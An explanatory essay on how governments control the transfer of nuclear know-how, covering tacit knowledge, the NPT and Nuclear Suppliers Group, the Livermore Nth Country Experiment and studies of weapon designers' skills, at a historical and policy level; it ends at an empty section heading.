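# Controlling the transfer of nuclear know-how: design information, technical assistance and deemed exports

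## What know-how adds to materials and equipment

Nuclear export controls are the rules by which governments decide which nuclear goods and knowledge may go abroad, and on what terms. Governments began by controlling goods. Inspectors can weigh uranium and customs officers can open crates, but knowledge is harder to control because the person who shares it still has it, and the recipient can carry it across a border in memory. States have still tried to control it in the form of drawings, training, consulting contracts and electronic files. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much knowledge contributes that materials and machines do not, and on how hard it is for a state to get that knowledge another way.

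### What a weapons programme needs

A nuclear weapon needs a design and fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, to sustain the chain reaction. A weapons programme also needs people who can produce the material and make the design work, which includes keeping a plant running and finding out why an attempt failed.

Producing the material usually takes the largest share of the effort. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with less than one percent uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons and most power reactors. Enrichment raises that share, and most modern plants do it with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that hold uranium in gas form. The spin pushes the slightly heavier molecules towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so operators link many in a cascade, each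 passing its product to the next.

While a reactor runs, some of the uranium in its fuel turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium chemically.

Civilian industry uses centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations, and some countries reprocess spent fuel to reuse the plutonium. An engineer can therefore learn much of what a weapons programme needs in a lawful civilian job, and a government could not forbid all such learning without also forbidding the civilian industry.

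### Written knowledge and practised skill

Explicit knowledge can be written down and copied. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people gain through practice or from someone who already has it, and documents convey it poorly. Export law defines "technology" as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. This information takes the form of technical data (blueprints, specifications, formulae, manuals) or technical assistance (instruction, training, working knowledge, consulting). Technical data conveys explicit knowledge. Technical assistance is the main way people pass on tacit knowledge, but it can also convey explicit knowledge, as when a consultant reads out a number.

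A firm can buy the machinery and manuals for making carbon fibre, the light, strong material used in aircraft parts and racing bicycles, and still struggle to produce good fibre consistently. *Examining intangible controls* (Stewart, 2016), a report for the Project Alpha research group at King's College London, describes Stewart's earlier study of Chinese producers, whose government had made domestic production a priority in its 2011 five-year plan. The firms legitimately bought equipment overseas, took over foreign companies and hired outside experts, but they still had not mastered making more than batch quantities of anything beyond the most common industrial grades. Industry specialists told Stewart that the obstacle was bringing all the components together, and that the producers would have to improve by stages.

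That account describes the situation around 2015 and rests partly on interviews with industry experts, so it is better evidence of delay than of a lasting barrier. It probably understates the difficulty for a weapons programme, because a smaller state working in secret could not shop openly for carbon fibre expertise as China could.

Stewart found that additive manufacturing (3D printing) still requires skill, even though the design is a file and the machine does the shaping. Skill is needed both to create the design and to set up the machine, because the right settings depend on the alloy, the surroundings and how the individual machine performs. He thought video calls might convey some tacit knowledge, but saw few signs that the need for skill would disappear. Montiel (2025) is more worried in *Intangible Threats*. He accepts that most people could not build an intercontinental missile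 from its blueprints, but thinks the gaps in expertise, infrastructure and materials are closing.

Stewart argues that a weapon design is worth guarding even though it is only a starting point. A state with skilled people of its own, or with help from abroad, could find and correct the faults in a design, and computer simulation makes that easier. He therefore rejects the argument that a leak does little harm because a would-be proliferator cannot tell a working design from an amateur's effort or a forgery.

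### The capability acquisition model

Stewart put these pieces together in his capability acquisition model, which borrows from the study of how organisations manage knowledge. To produce any item, a maker must combine equipment, materials, explicit information and tacit knowledge. Even with all four, the maker usually has to try, fail and adjust repeatedly, getting nearer to the target each time.

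In the 2016 version, Stewart drew the progress as rings and numbered them with technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that NASA first developed in the 1970s. Level 1, the outer ring, is the observation of a basic principle. Level 4 is validation of the technology in a laboratory, and level 9, at the centre, is a system proven in operation. He added the scale so that the model could cover research and development, which can fall under export controls even before anything is built.

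Controls that deny a state one of the four inputs slow every round that depends on it, but the state may be able to develop that input itself. This includes tacit knowledge, which people with a solid grounding in the discipline can develop by trial and error, given time.

The model also suggests that the help that matters most comes mostly from engineers and scientists who have worked for a government. Because tacit knowledge is specific to its context, they provide most of the help that bears directly on a weapon (levels 6 to 9 in Stewart's scheme). Contract research and university courses tend to fall at levels 4 and 5. They give the recipient skills that must then be adapted through further experiments. Levels 1 to 3 are basic science.

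The model organises evidence but does not weight the four inputs or predict a delay in years. Stewart applied it to around ten cases, which he chose to explore different aspects of the problem, and he warns that public information on each was limited. Such cases can show how knowledge moves, but not how often it does or how much a given transfer helped.

### How knowledge gets out

The oldest way to transfer know-how is through documents such as reports, manuals and drawings. Electronic files hold the same content but don't pass through customs, and a thief can copy them from a server in the owner's country. Export licensing mainly deals with transfers the exporter intends and does little about theft.

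Teaching passes on skill as well as facts. Stewart's cases include "Dr Germ", a scientist who studied in Britain before returning to Iraq to work on its biological weapons programme. Employment gives longer exposure than any course, and often access to documents. The best-known nuclear example is A.Q. Khan, who took centrifuge designs from his workplace in the Netherlands to Pakistan. Consultants and contract researchers sell solutions to particular problems. Researchers in Norway, for instance, evaluated nuclear fuel for the Brazilian Navy. Stewart put that work at readiness level 7, close to a finished system, and found that no control list covered it.

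One person can transfer know-how through several channels. In another case, an American academic gave a Chinese student access to export-controlled information and also gave a presentation in China on findings from controlled research.

### What the treaty covers

International law on the subject starts with the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. According to Hood (2026), the treaty's central idea is that only five states can possess nuclear weapons: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The treaty defines them as the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

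Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire one. This wording is broad enough to cover a drawing, a lecture or a week of advice, but it binds only those five states. Article II forbids the other parties to seek or receive help in making a weapon. Neither article expressly forbids a non-nuclear-weapon state from giving such help.

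Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty governs civilian nuclear trade. It bars every party from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissile material, unless safeguards apply. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify peaceful use.

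Article III.2 does not mention technology. A supplier that insisted on safeguards for a centrifuge could send the drawings for one without breaching the article. Argentina, speaking for the main group of nuclear exporters, told the treaty's review conference in August 2022 that the article does not cover exports of technology, such as the design information for a reactor; the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the statement. The omission makes some sense, because inspectors account for material and cannot take an inventory of what an engineer knows. But the treaty's articles mention technological information only as something to share. In Article IV, the parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information for peaceful uses.

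### From the Zangger Committee to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The treaty left "especially designed or prepared" undefined. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a meaning and on export terms that would keep competition fair. According to the committee's papers in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, they wrote one memorandum on nuclear material and another on equipment, and the IAEA published both in September 1974. These became known as the "trigger list" because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards. The Zangger Committee still exists, with 39 members, and last amended its list in November 2025. Its understandings have no status in international law, and each member applies them through its own export laws. Since the committee's job is to interpret Article III.2, its list includes only what that article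 covers.

India's 1974 test of a nuclear explosive exposed major gaps in suppliers' controls over material and technology (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, 2025). The next year, seven governments (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) began meeting in London. More governments joined this "London Club", which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The group recounts this history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

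The NSG's first guidelines, which the IAEA published in *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978), went beyond the treaty by setting common criteria for technology transfers. A recipient can copy a plant once it knows how the plant works, so the guidelines also covered plants that the recipient later built itself. A state that received enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water technology had to accept safeguards on any plant of the same type that it built within an agreed period, even if it argued that the new plant was its own work. A recipient of enrichment technology also had to agree not to produce uranium enriched above 20 percent without the supplier's consent.

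On the day they adopted the guidelines, Belgium, Japan and Switzerland each told the IAEA in writing that they could not yet fully apply the technology principles because they lacked the necessary laws. All three promised to apply them once they had such laws. They made no such reservation about equipment.

The group then did little from 1978 until 1991, when it was revived by a recommendation from the treaty's 1990 review conference and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. Iraq, a party to the treaty, had bought dual-use items, meaning goods with ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear ones, that the guidelines did not cover, and had begun making trigger-list equipment out of them. Iraq's case shows Stewart's model from the buyer's side, since a state with enough know-how can get around a ban on a machine by building it. In 1992 the NSG responded with a second list, for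 dual-use goods and the technology related to them. Under an early text of the *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, suppliers should get a statement of where and how the buyer will use the item, and an assurance that neither the item nor "any replica thereof" will serve a nuclear explosive or an unsafeguarded fuel cycle. In the same year the group made safeguards on all of a non-nuclear-weapon state's nuclear activities a condition of new trigger-list supplies.

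No list can be complete, and in 2004 the NSG added a catch-all control. It lets a government stop an unlisted item that is, or may be, meant for a nuclear weapons programme.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has 48 participating governments. It decides by consensus, has no formal secretariat and takes no collective decisions on licences. Its guidelines are not legally binding, so their force depends on each government's laws and how well its officials enforce them. In the United States, three agencies share the work, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Nuclear Suppliers Group*: the Department of Energy regulates unclassified nuclear technology and assistance, the NRC regulates nuclear equipment and material, and the Department of Commerce handles dual-use items. A licence for a machine and a licence to explain how it works may therefore come from different agencies. The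 NSG was still working on controls on know-how fifty years after its founding. At its July 2025 meeting in Cape Town, it endorsed a paper on controlling intangible transfers, which the group's *Good Practices* page describes as an overview of practical measures.

Many developing countries regard the whole arrangement as a cartel that denies them technology Article IV promises them. China, though an NSG member, takes a similar view and has sponsored three UN General Assembly resolutions on the subject since 2021. The United States has replied that Article IV gives no unconditional right, and that a supplier may first judge whether a transfer fits the treaty's aims. The NSG says that its members have refused listed items to few treaty parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes.

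Outsiders have trouble checking that last claim because the group publishes no figures on approvals or denials. The nearest substitute comes from Maletta and colleagues, who report that EU members refused 813 export licences for dual-use goods of all kinds in 2022, worth 0.04 percent of the value of all EU goods exports. Most exports need no licence, so this percentage is a poor guide to an applicant's chances. The studies they cite on why some countries succeed in building civilian nuclear power and others do not may be more informative. Those studies mostly point to domestic politics and economics and to shocks such as reactor accidents, and tend not to single out export controls.

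## Deciding whether weapon design information is worth protecting: the Nth Country Experiment

Protecting a weapon design achieves more if other states would struggle to produce one themselves. Between 1964 and 1967 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, tested how hard this is by asking a few young physicists with no background in weapons work to design an atomic bomb using only published sources. The name "Nth Country Experiment" came from intelligence jargon. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified records, American analysts had wondered which country would be the fourth to get the bomb, and began to speak of an unknown "Nth country" after France tested one in 1960.

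In the usual account, given in *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003), three postdocs with no nuclear knowledge could design a working bomb. *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (Nautilus, 2026) ends with the inference people often draw from this, that countries were held back by lack of access to plutonium and uranium, not by lack of know-how. If so, governments gain little by guarding weapon designs and should concentrate on material. The project's surviving records support the claim about material better than the claim about know-how.

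### The rules

*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) divided the task of acquiring a small stockpile into two technical problems, making the fissile material and designing the weapon. The experiment dealt only with the design. James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapons designer, coordinated the technical correspondence with the participants and edited the report.

The participants had to aim for a "militarily significant yield" (explosive force), but were given no figure. Their instructions said that a few such weapons should give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations". They also had to assume that a workshop could make any material into any shape, so the experiment did not cover manufacturing or procurement.

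David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in May 1964, and Robert Selden, an Army officer on assignment to the laboratory, joined them in March 1965. All three had finished physics doctorates in 1964 on subjects far from weapons, such as liquid helium in Selden's case. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden had taken a one-semester course from a professor who had worked at the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and had attended a three-hour Army presentation on the effects of nuclear weapons.

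The designers worked inside the laboratory, surrounded by people who knew the answers, so the supervising committee insisted on written communication and all contact went through A. J. Hudgins. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that the committee wanted to avoid leaks through raised eyebrows and surprised expressions. The committee also volunteered no information. Frank compared its members to the New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether a road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is heading the other way.

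When the designers wanted an experiment or a large calculation, they described it on paper and the committee sent back a result. Livermore's senior staff acted as the country's supporting laboratories, using only techniques from the open literature.

Dobson and Selden kept a careful record of possible leaks. Selden once heard a colleague next door start describing a problem at the blackboard, and left the area at once. The colleague later told him that listening would probably have disqualified him. Another time, a secretary rushed round the department collecting notices of a seminar because someone had sent them out before the subject was declassified. The two men concluded from the commotion that the subject mattered to the laboratory. They reported no exposure to classified documents other than their own, but the seminar incident shows how easily someone already working on the problem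 can pick up a hint.

### From a first design to a final one

The basic ideas were easy to find. The designers acknowledged that W. Davidon and two co-authors had reached the same first level of understanding in a 1960 report for the National Planning Association, a private policy group. By December 1965 the Livermore team had a first complete design.

They then spent another year on the design. They wanted calculations good enough to convince them it would work, and thought these would take a month or two. They kept underestimating the time throughout 1966. They wrote that if they had known how long the calculations would take, they would have submitted something like the earlier version.

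The whole project took about three person-years, half of them in 1966, when Selden worked full time and Dobson half time. The designers estimated that writing their main report took half a person-year, while Frank later said that reports and other documentation took almost half of the total effort. The design work itself may therefore have taken less than the three person-years usually quoted.

Nobody built the device. The designers listed what they would measure in a test, changed their predicted yield at the last minute in February 1967, and corrected their report in March. In April the laboratory's test group told them to assume that the bomb had gone off and gave them results. On 10 April the committee held a small party, with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club", to celebrate "N = 6", as there were five nuclear powers at the time.

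### Whether the bomb would have worked

Dobson recalled more than thirty years later that Frank took the designers aside after their final briefing at Livermore and told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Its force would have been on the same order of magnitude as that of the Hiroshima bomb.

Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, objected in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that "the same order of magnitude" means little without a number. His own guess, which he called a hunch, was a few kilotons at most. A kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. His stronger evidence was a critique that two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, contributed to the 1967 report. The laboratory's calculations, made with computer codes that the designers never had, differed from two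 of the designers' figures, and Eby and Germain thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Government reviewers have blacked out most of the rest of the critique, including the size of the differences. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) still treated the outcome as undetermined.

The documents that the National Security Archive published in January 2025 make it much more likely that the experiment succeeded. Fulton (1967), in *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, told State Department colleagues that the three physicists had achieved a "workable" design. Fulton worked on political-military affairs and was repeating what he had heard at a briefing, so this is weak evidence on its own. Frank's statement is stronger evidence because he had edited the laboratory's own evaluation. When he introduced the briefings in 1968, he told officials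 with weapons clearances that the experiment had been a success and that they could treat this one fact as unclassified.

Eby and Germain's doubts are compatible with that, because a bomb's yield could fall well short of the prediction and still be large enough to matter to a neighbour. But the laboratory never defined its threshold and the government has never released the calculated yield, so outsiders can't tell whether the design passed comfortably or barely. Dobson's memory of the verdict also calls for some caution, because he and his colleagues recorded in 1969 that the laboratory gave the designers their test results in April 1967, before the briefings began, not at the end of them.

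### Where the cost of a first weapon lies

C. R. Henry, another member of the Livermore staff, estimated what a country would need to make five to ten weapons a year. Parts of the estimate survive in the report Frank edited.

| | Cost to build | Cost to run, per year | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon design | No plant needed | None | About three person-years in total |
| Plutonium reactor and processing plants | About $60 million | About $10 million | Several hundred |
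| Weapon factory | Withheld | Withheld | About 400 |

The country pays nearly all of the fixed cost to get its first weapon. It spends $60 million before it has any plutonium, and $10 million more for each year of operation. Once the plants run at the planned rate, the plutonium for each further weapon costs $1 million to $2 million in operating expenses.

The design would cost very little compared with these sums. Suppose each physicist cost $100,000 a year, a generous estimate for the 1960s even with computer time included. Three person-years would then cost $300,000, or half of one percent of the price of the plutonium plants. The factory's 400 employees would put in the same amount of labour in about two working days.

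Henry's figures are rough. He took reactor prices from the trade press, including $60 million for a Canadian power reactor in Pakistan, and from a document on plutonium production at Savannah River, an American weapons plant. He assumed that the country would buy abroad whatever the world market offered, and that the factory could be housed in an existing ordnance works. He did not estimate how long construction would take. He also wrote before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a reactor from a foreign supplier comes with safeguards. A country that had to build its own reactor in secret would probably pay more, so the design would be an even smaller share of the total cost.

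The Manhattan Project divided its money in a similar way. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $1,188 million for Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium; $390 million for Hanford, which produced plutonium; and $74 million for Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. Oak Ridge and Hanford together cost about 21 times as much as Los Alamos.

Even so, Los Alamos cost more than Henry's whole plutonium complex, before adjusting for twenty years of inflation. A later country could do the job for less, because Los Alamos was the first laboratory of its kind and pursued several approaches at once. But its staff also ran experiments, shaped the materials and assembled the bombs, and Livermore's rules excluded nearly all of this work. The three person-years produced only a design on paper, so the comparison omits the rest of what a weapons laboratory does. The price of Henry's factory might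 fill some of that gap, but the reviewers withheld it.

The experiment also leaves out the know-how for producing the material, because the designers assumed that they already had the material. R. A. James, who wrote the report's appendix on weapon materials, thought that a team of 10 to 20 chemical engineers would have no trouble designing and building a plant for any of the processes he reviewed. But James worked for an organisation with two decades of experience of such materials, and people in that position may forget how much of what they know is unwritten. The experiment did not test his opinion. A finding that plutonium is the expensive part is therefore no argument against protecting knowledge of how to make it.

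### Who could have repeated it

Officials at the briefings asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, and Frank suggested not. Livermore was strict in hiring physicists and stricter with postdocs, because it wanted evidence that they could do independent research. Frank placed the three designers in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. The "no experience" in Stober's title fairly describes their knowledge of weapons, but they were very good at learning physics.

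They could also send calculations to Livermore's computers, which few countries could have matched in 1964, and use a library with a large stock of work on explosives. Since 1945 scientists had published a great deal on shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors, some of it through Atoms for Peace, the American programme to spread civilian nuclear technology. The physicists in the experiment also knew that a bomb was possible, which nobody at Los Alamos had known for certain. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, testified in 1945 that the big secret was "that the thing went off" (Burr, 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*).

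In some ways, though, the designers had a harder time than a government team, which would have been larger and free of the experiment's rules. Two of the designers worked part time. They could not talk to anyone who understood the problem, and Frank thought they lacked the vital experience of explaining and defending their ideas to colleagues with different training. Putting every request in writing was slow. At first they also put off some questions and left others unasked because they didn't want to look foolish to the senior staff who would read them.

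These influences pull in opposite directions, and a single trial cannot show their net effect. The one team that tried succeeded, which shows that people of that ability could do it with that support, but gives no success rate for weaker teams. The computing advantage, at least, has since disappeared, because an ordinary laptop far outperforms the machines of the 1960s.

### The choice of the harder bomb

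In 1945 the United States dropped a gun-type bomb made with enriched uranium on Hiroshima and an implosion bomb made with plutonium on Nagasaki. The Livermore designers' imaginary country could afford only one of the two materials. They chose plutonium and implosion, although they knew the gun type was easier, because they thought implosion was more efficient and had more potential for later development. They also admitted that it seemed the more sophisticated and therefore more appealing problem.

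Eby and Germain thought this made sense for a scientist but less sense for a government, which might care more about quick results. They also objected that the designers had favoured plutonium partly because producing it would force the country to develop reactor technology. They doubted that anyone would ask weapon scientists to settle the nation's economic policy.

The designers said they could have submitted a gun-type bomb much sooner. If they were right, three person-years overstates the effort needed for a first design.

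The cost of enriching uranium might have outweighed that saving, however. The designers assumed that the two materials cost about the same, but in the Brookings figures the three wartime enrichment plants at Oak Ridge cost about $1 billion together, against $390 million for plutonium production at Hanford. On those figures, a government that chose uranium to save a year or two of its physicists' time would have spent many times the value of that time on the more expensive plants. The wartime plants were a first attempt, built in a hurry, and centrifuges later made enrichment much cheaper. A country's choice of bomb depends mostly on which material it can get.

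### Blueprints and understanding

In his introduction to the briefings, Frank said it was widely believed after the Second World War that the atomic bomb had a secret which someone could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper. He said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people would think that knowledge and understanding were much harder to transfer and at least as important to a design programme. The National Security Archive reads this as a point about tacit knowledge.

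The Nth Country designers at Livermore learned a good deal from written sources, without stolen blueprints or experienced colleagues, but they ended without a reason for other people to trust their design. They completed it after nineteen months, needed another year to believe in it themselves, and then met two professionals who thought they were overconfident. Wellerstein argues that confidence is the hardest part of designing a nuclear weapon. He points out that American and Soviet designers gained that confidence by correcting their equations against a long record of test explosions. The Livermore team thought their own design was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

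This suggests that designs of bombs that have already worked most deserve protection, along with test data and the computer codes that weapon designers have checked against those data. General principles had leaked into the open literature by 1960, and a capable team could produce a plausible drawing. A proven design is far more useful to a state than an untested one of its own because it answers the question that took the Livermore designers longest, which was whether the bomb would work. Test data and checked codes are valuable for the same reason. Frank's caution still applies, since the recipients would need people who understood what they had been given. The experiment indicates that a state might find or train such people in a few years, so it fits Stewart's view that a leaked design is a useful starting point for a state with skilled staff.

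### Secret results from public sources

The three physicists worked from unclassified books, but the design they produced was classified. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as Restricted Data from the moment anyone creates it, whatever the sources, and officials call it "born classified". The laboratory therefore gave the physicists security clearances before they had anything to protect, and their notebooks became classified as they filled them. The briefing on the experiment was classified Secret. The only public facts were that the experiment had used unclassified sources and that it had succeeded.

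Those two facts alone probably revealed something, much as Groves said the first explosion had, but the details would have revealed more. The designers remarked that a major part of the problem was coming up with the right questions, and their notebooks would have given a reader the questions, the answers and a guide to the useful literature. This is the best argument for the government's most peculiar decision, to withhold the whole bibliography even though every item in it was public.

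The Energy Department released part of the 1967 report in 1995, at the request of the National Security Archive. Frank wrote that he would summarise the conclusions in two statements, but the reviewers removed both. Burr, who edited the Archive's 2003 account, found it hard to fault their caution at a time when al-Qaeda was seeking a bomb.

The January 2025 release included the 1967 report, Fulton's memorandum and the newly declassified 1969 report, which contains a transcript of the briefing and a long list of questions from the audience. Most of what is now public about how the committee kept hints out, how good the designers were and what Frank thought of blueprints comes from the 1969 report. Reviewers cut parts of it, including the answer to a question about what the designers, knowing what they now knew, would tell their spies to steal. The Archive considers the cuts excessive, because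 the reviewers may have removed material that the department had already released in the 1967 report, and it has appealed.

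## Judging how far hands-on skill slows a programme

The Nth Country Experiment ended with a design on paper. A state that wants a weapon must also cast the metal, mould the explosives and make the parts work together, and people learn much of this by doing it. Governments can slow a programme by keeping experienced people away from it, even after the drawings have leaked, but this achieves much less if competent engineers can pick up the skills in months rather than years.

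*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists of technology MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), makes the best-known case that skill is a serious obstacle. MacKenzie reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They argued against the common view that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They reasoned that documents last as long as someone keeps a copy, but a skill that nobody practises decays, and it disappears if the last people who have it die without teaching anyone. If weapons depend on such skill, a country that stopped designing and producing them for perhaps two generations could be left with drawings it no longer knew how to use, and would then have to reinvent the weapon.

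### What weapon designers reported

The physicists who planned Los Alamos expected a fairly easy job. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn John Manley planned a laboratory for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

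Some of the growth came because plutonium from reactors unexpectedly behaved differently from the first tiny samples. But many of the hardest problems were practical problems in metallurgy, explosives and electrical engineering. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the physicists may simply have lacked written knowledge from those fields. They think the historical record suggests that the missing knowledge was tacit, but historians had not studied that record with this question in mind.

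To find out whether computers had since made skill less important, the two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, mostly from Los Alamos and Livermore. They did most of the interviews between 1989 and 1991. They had no security clearances, and they asked about the process of designing weapons, not about particular weapons.

By then a typical design program had between 100,000 and a million lines of code, but the designers did not trust it on its own. One said that the programs explained 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. Even after correcting a program against earlier tests, they thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it. Even a successful test left doubts, because instruments mostly recorded the overall result, and several models could explain that result.

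Designers therefore relied on judgement about which parts of a calculation to trust and which small changes would matter. They learned it by working beside older colleagues. Interviewees said that a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully competent. One of them put the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s at about fifty. Another had tried and failed to write the knowledge down in a classified textbook. Production also needed judgement. When a part had a nick or a scratch, the factory asked the laboratory whether it mattered, and Livermore's designers dealt with 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

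Many of the interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress experience and testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the laboratories' computer specialists did not claim their programs were enough. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined weapons, in which a small error can spoil the result. Larger, simpler weapons tolerate more error, and a new nuclear state would probably start with one of those, so the interviews may exaggerate how much skill it needs.

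### Programmes that started with different amounts of help

The histories of other countries' programmes provided another test. If written knowledge were enough, a state with fissile material and a good description of a weapon could copy it easily. If tacit knowledge mattered, the state would have to repeat much of the original work and might end up with a different weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi tabulated all the national programmes they believed had succeeded and looked closely at the well-documented ones. They added Livermore, as a second American laboratory, and Iraq, which had tried and failed. Because they chose mainly successes, their cases are weak evidence of how often a lack of skill makes a programme fail.

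| Programme | Help with the weapon | Start | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None from an earlier programme | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | Detailed description from espionage | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | More than twenty Los Alamos veterans | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | None known | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | Soviet training and plant designs, with little on the weapon | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 |

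The Soviet Union had the best documents. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed it a diagram and description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, includes the recollection of a Soviet physicist who, after the war, found about 10,000 pages of reports, most of them American, in the intelligence service's safes.

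Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, decided that copying the American bomb was safer than relying on his own team's design. He first asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Khariton had his colleagues' reputation to defend, and the documents clearly did let the Soviet team pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies that espionage saved two or three years.

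Britain had people with direct experience, but fewer papers. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended cooperation, and the British team had left its written records at Los Alamos, so its members helped compile a working manual from memory. They hoped to copy the American bomb without repeating "all the laborious Los Alamos work". But they had not worked on every part of the bomb, and knowing what a component should look like was not enough to make it. A 1944 plan had envisaged fewer than 400 staff for postwar atomic research, including weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them on weapons alone. The British also changed the design twice, so the bomb they built was not a copy.

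The Soviet Union helped China mostly with materials and training. It supplied a reactor and design data for a uranium-separation plant and trained thousands of engineers, but broke a 1957 promise to provide a prototype bomb. The Chinese remembered the Soviet weapon designers as "mute monks" who would read but not speak. When the Soviet advisers left in 1960, the two weapon designers among them left shredded notes that the Chinese could still read and use. China tested its first bomb four years later. The programme involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants with basic training in finding and refining uranium.

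These times don't show that help saved years. The Americans went first and were the fastest, and France took as long as Britain without any known help from experienced designers. But the comparison is crude, because a country's speed also depended on how quickly it could produce fissile material and how much it spent. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate how long it takes to design a weapon. They have better evidence about the work involved, because in every well-documented case teams struggled with a long list of practical problems, even when they had a description of a weapon that worked.

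The test results give their argument less support. Livermore had access to Los Alamos's papers, yet its first two tests failed in 1953 and it had no success until 1955. That was partly because it had deliberately tried something new. The foreign programmes' first tests all seem to have worked, which suggests that a careful team can learn what it needs without an experienced teacher, though it may need a large staff and several years.

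### Why the bomb is only partly "uninventable"

MacKenzie and Spinardi's conclusion is weaker than the word "uninvention" suggests. After a long break, people would still know that a bomb was possible and which general approaches had worked. They could learn related skills in the nuclear power industry, or from engineers who use shaped explosions for other purposes. Skill also seems to matter less in moving from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb, since three of the four countries that took this step after the United States did it faster than the United States had.

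A group that wanted only a crude weapon might also manage with less skill. Nobody is known to have tried, and experts disagree about the chances of success. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that someone who had obtained the material could feasibly build a crude weapon. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, dismissed the idea of building one secretly in a garage. Taylor later co-wrote an analysis that still described a crude weapon as possible but put more emphasis on the need for experienced people.

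The two sociologists compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction because it slows a programme, perhaps enough for intelligence agencies to notice the programme in time. Governments would still have to control fissile material and persuade states that they are safer without weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, has since included the erosion of tacit knowledge in a broader account of how a state could permanently dismantle its weapons complex.

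Skills might also disappear by accident after testing stops. During a voluntary halt that began in 1958, American designers grew more confident in their computer programs, but a later test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. The United States has now gone decades without a nuclear test. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, its weapons laboratories have trained a new generation of designers using supercomputers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Senior managers still say that the reliability of the weapons rests on expert judgement. Training has kept the profession from disappearing, but without full tests it is hard to know whether the new designers' judgement is as good as their predecessors'.

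### Small teams and simple centrifuges

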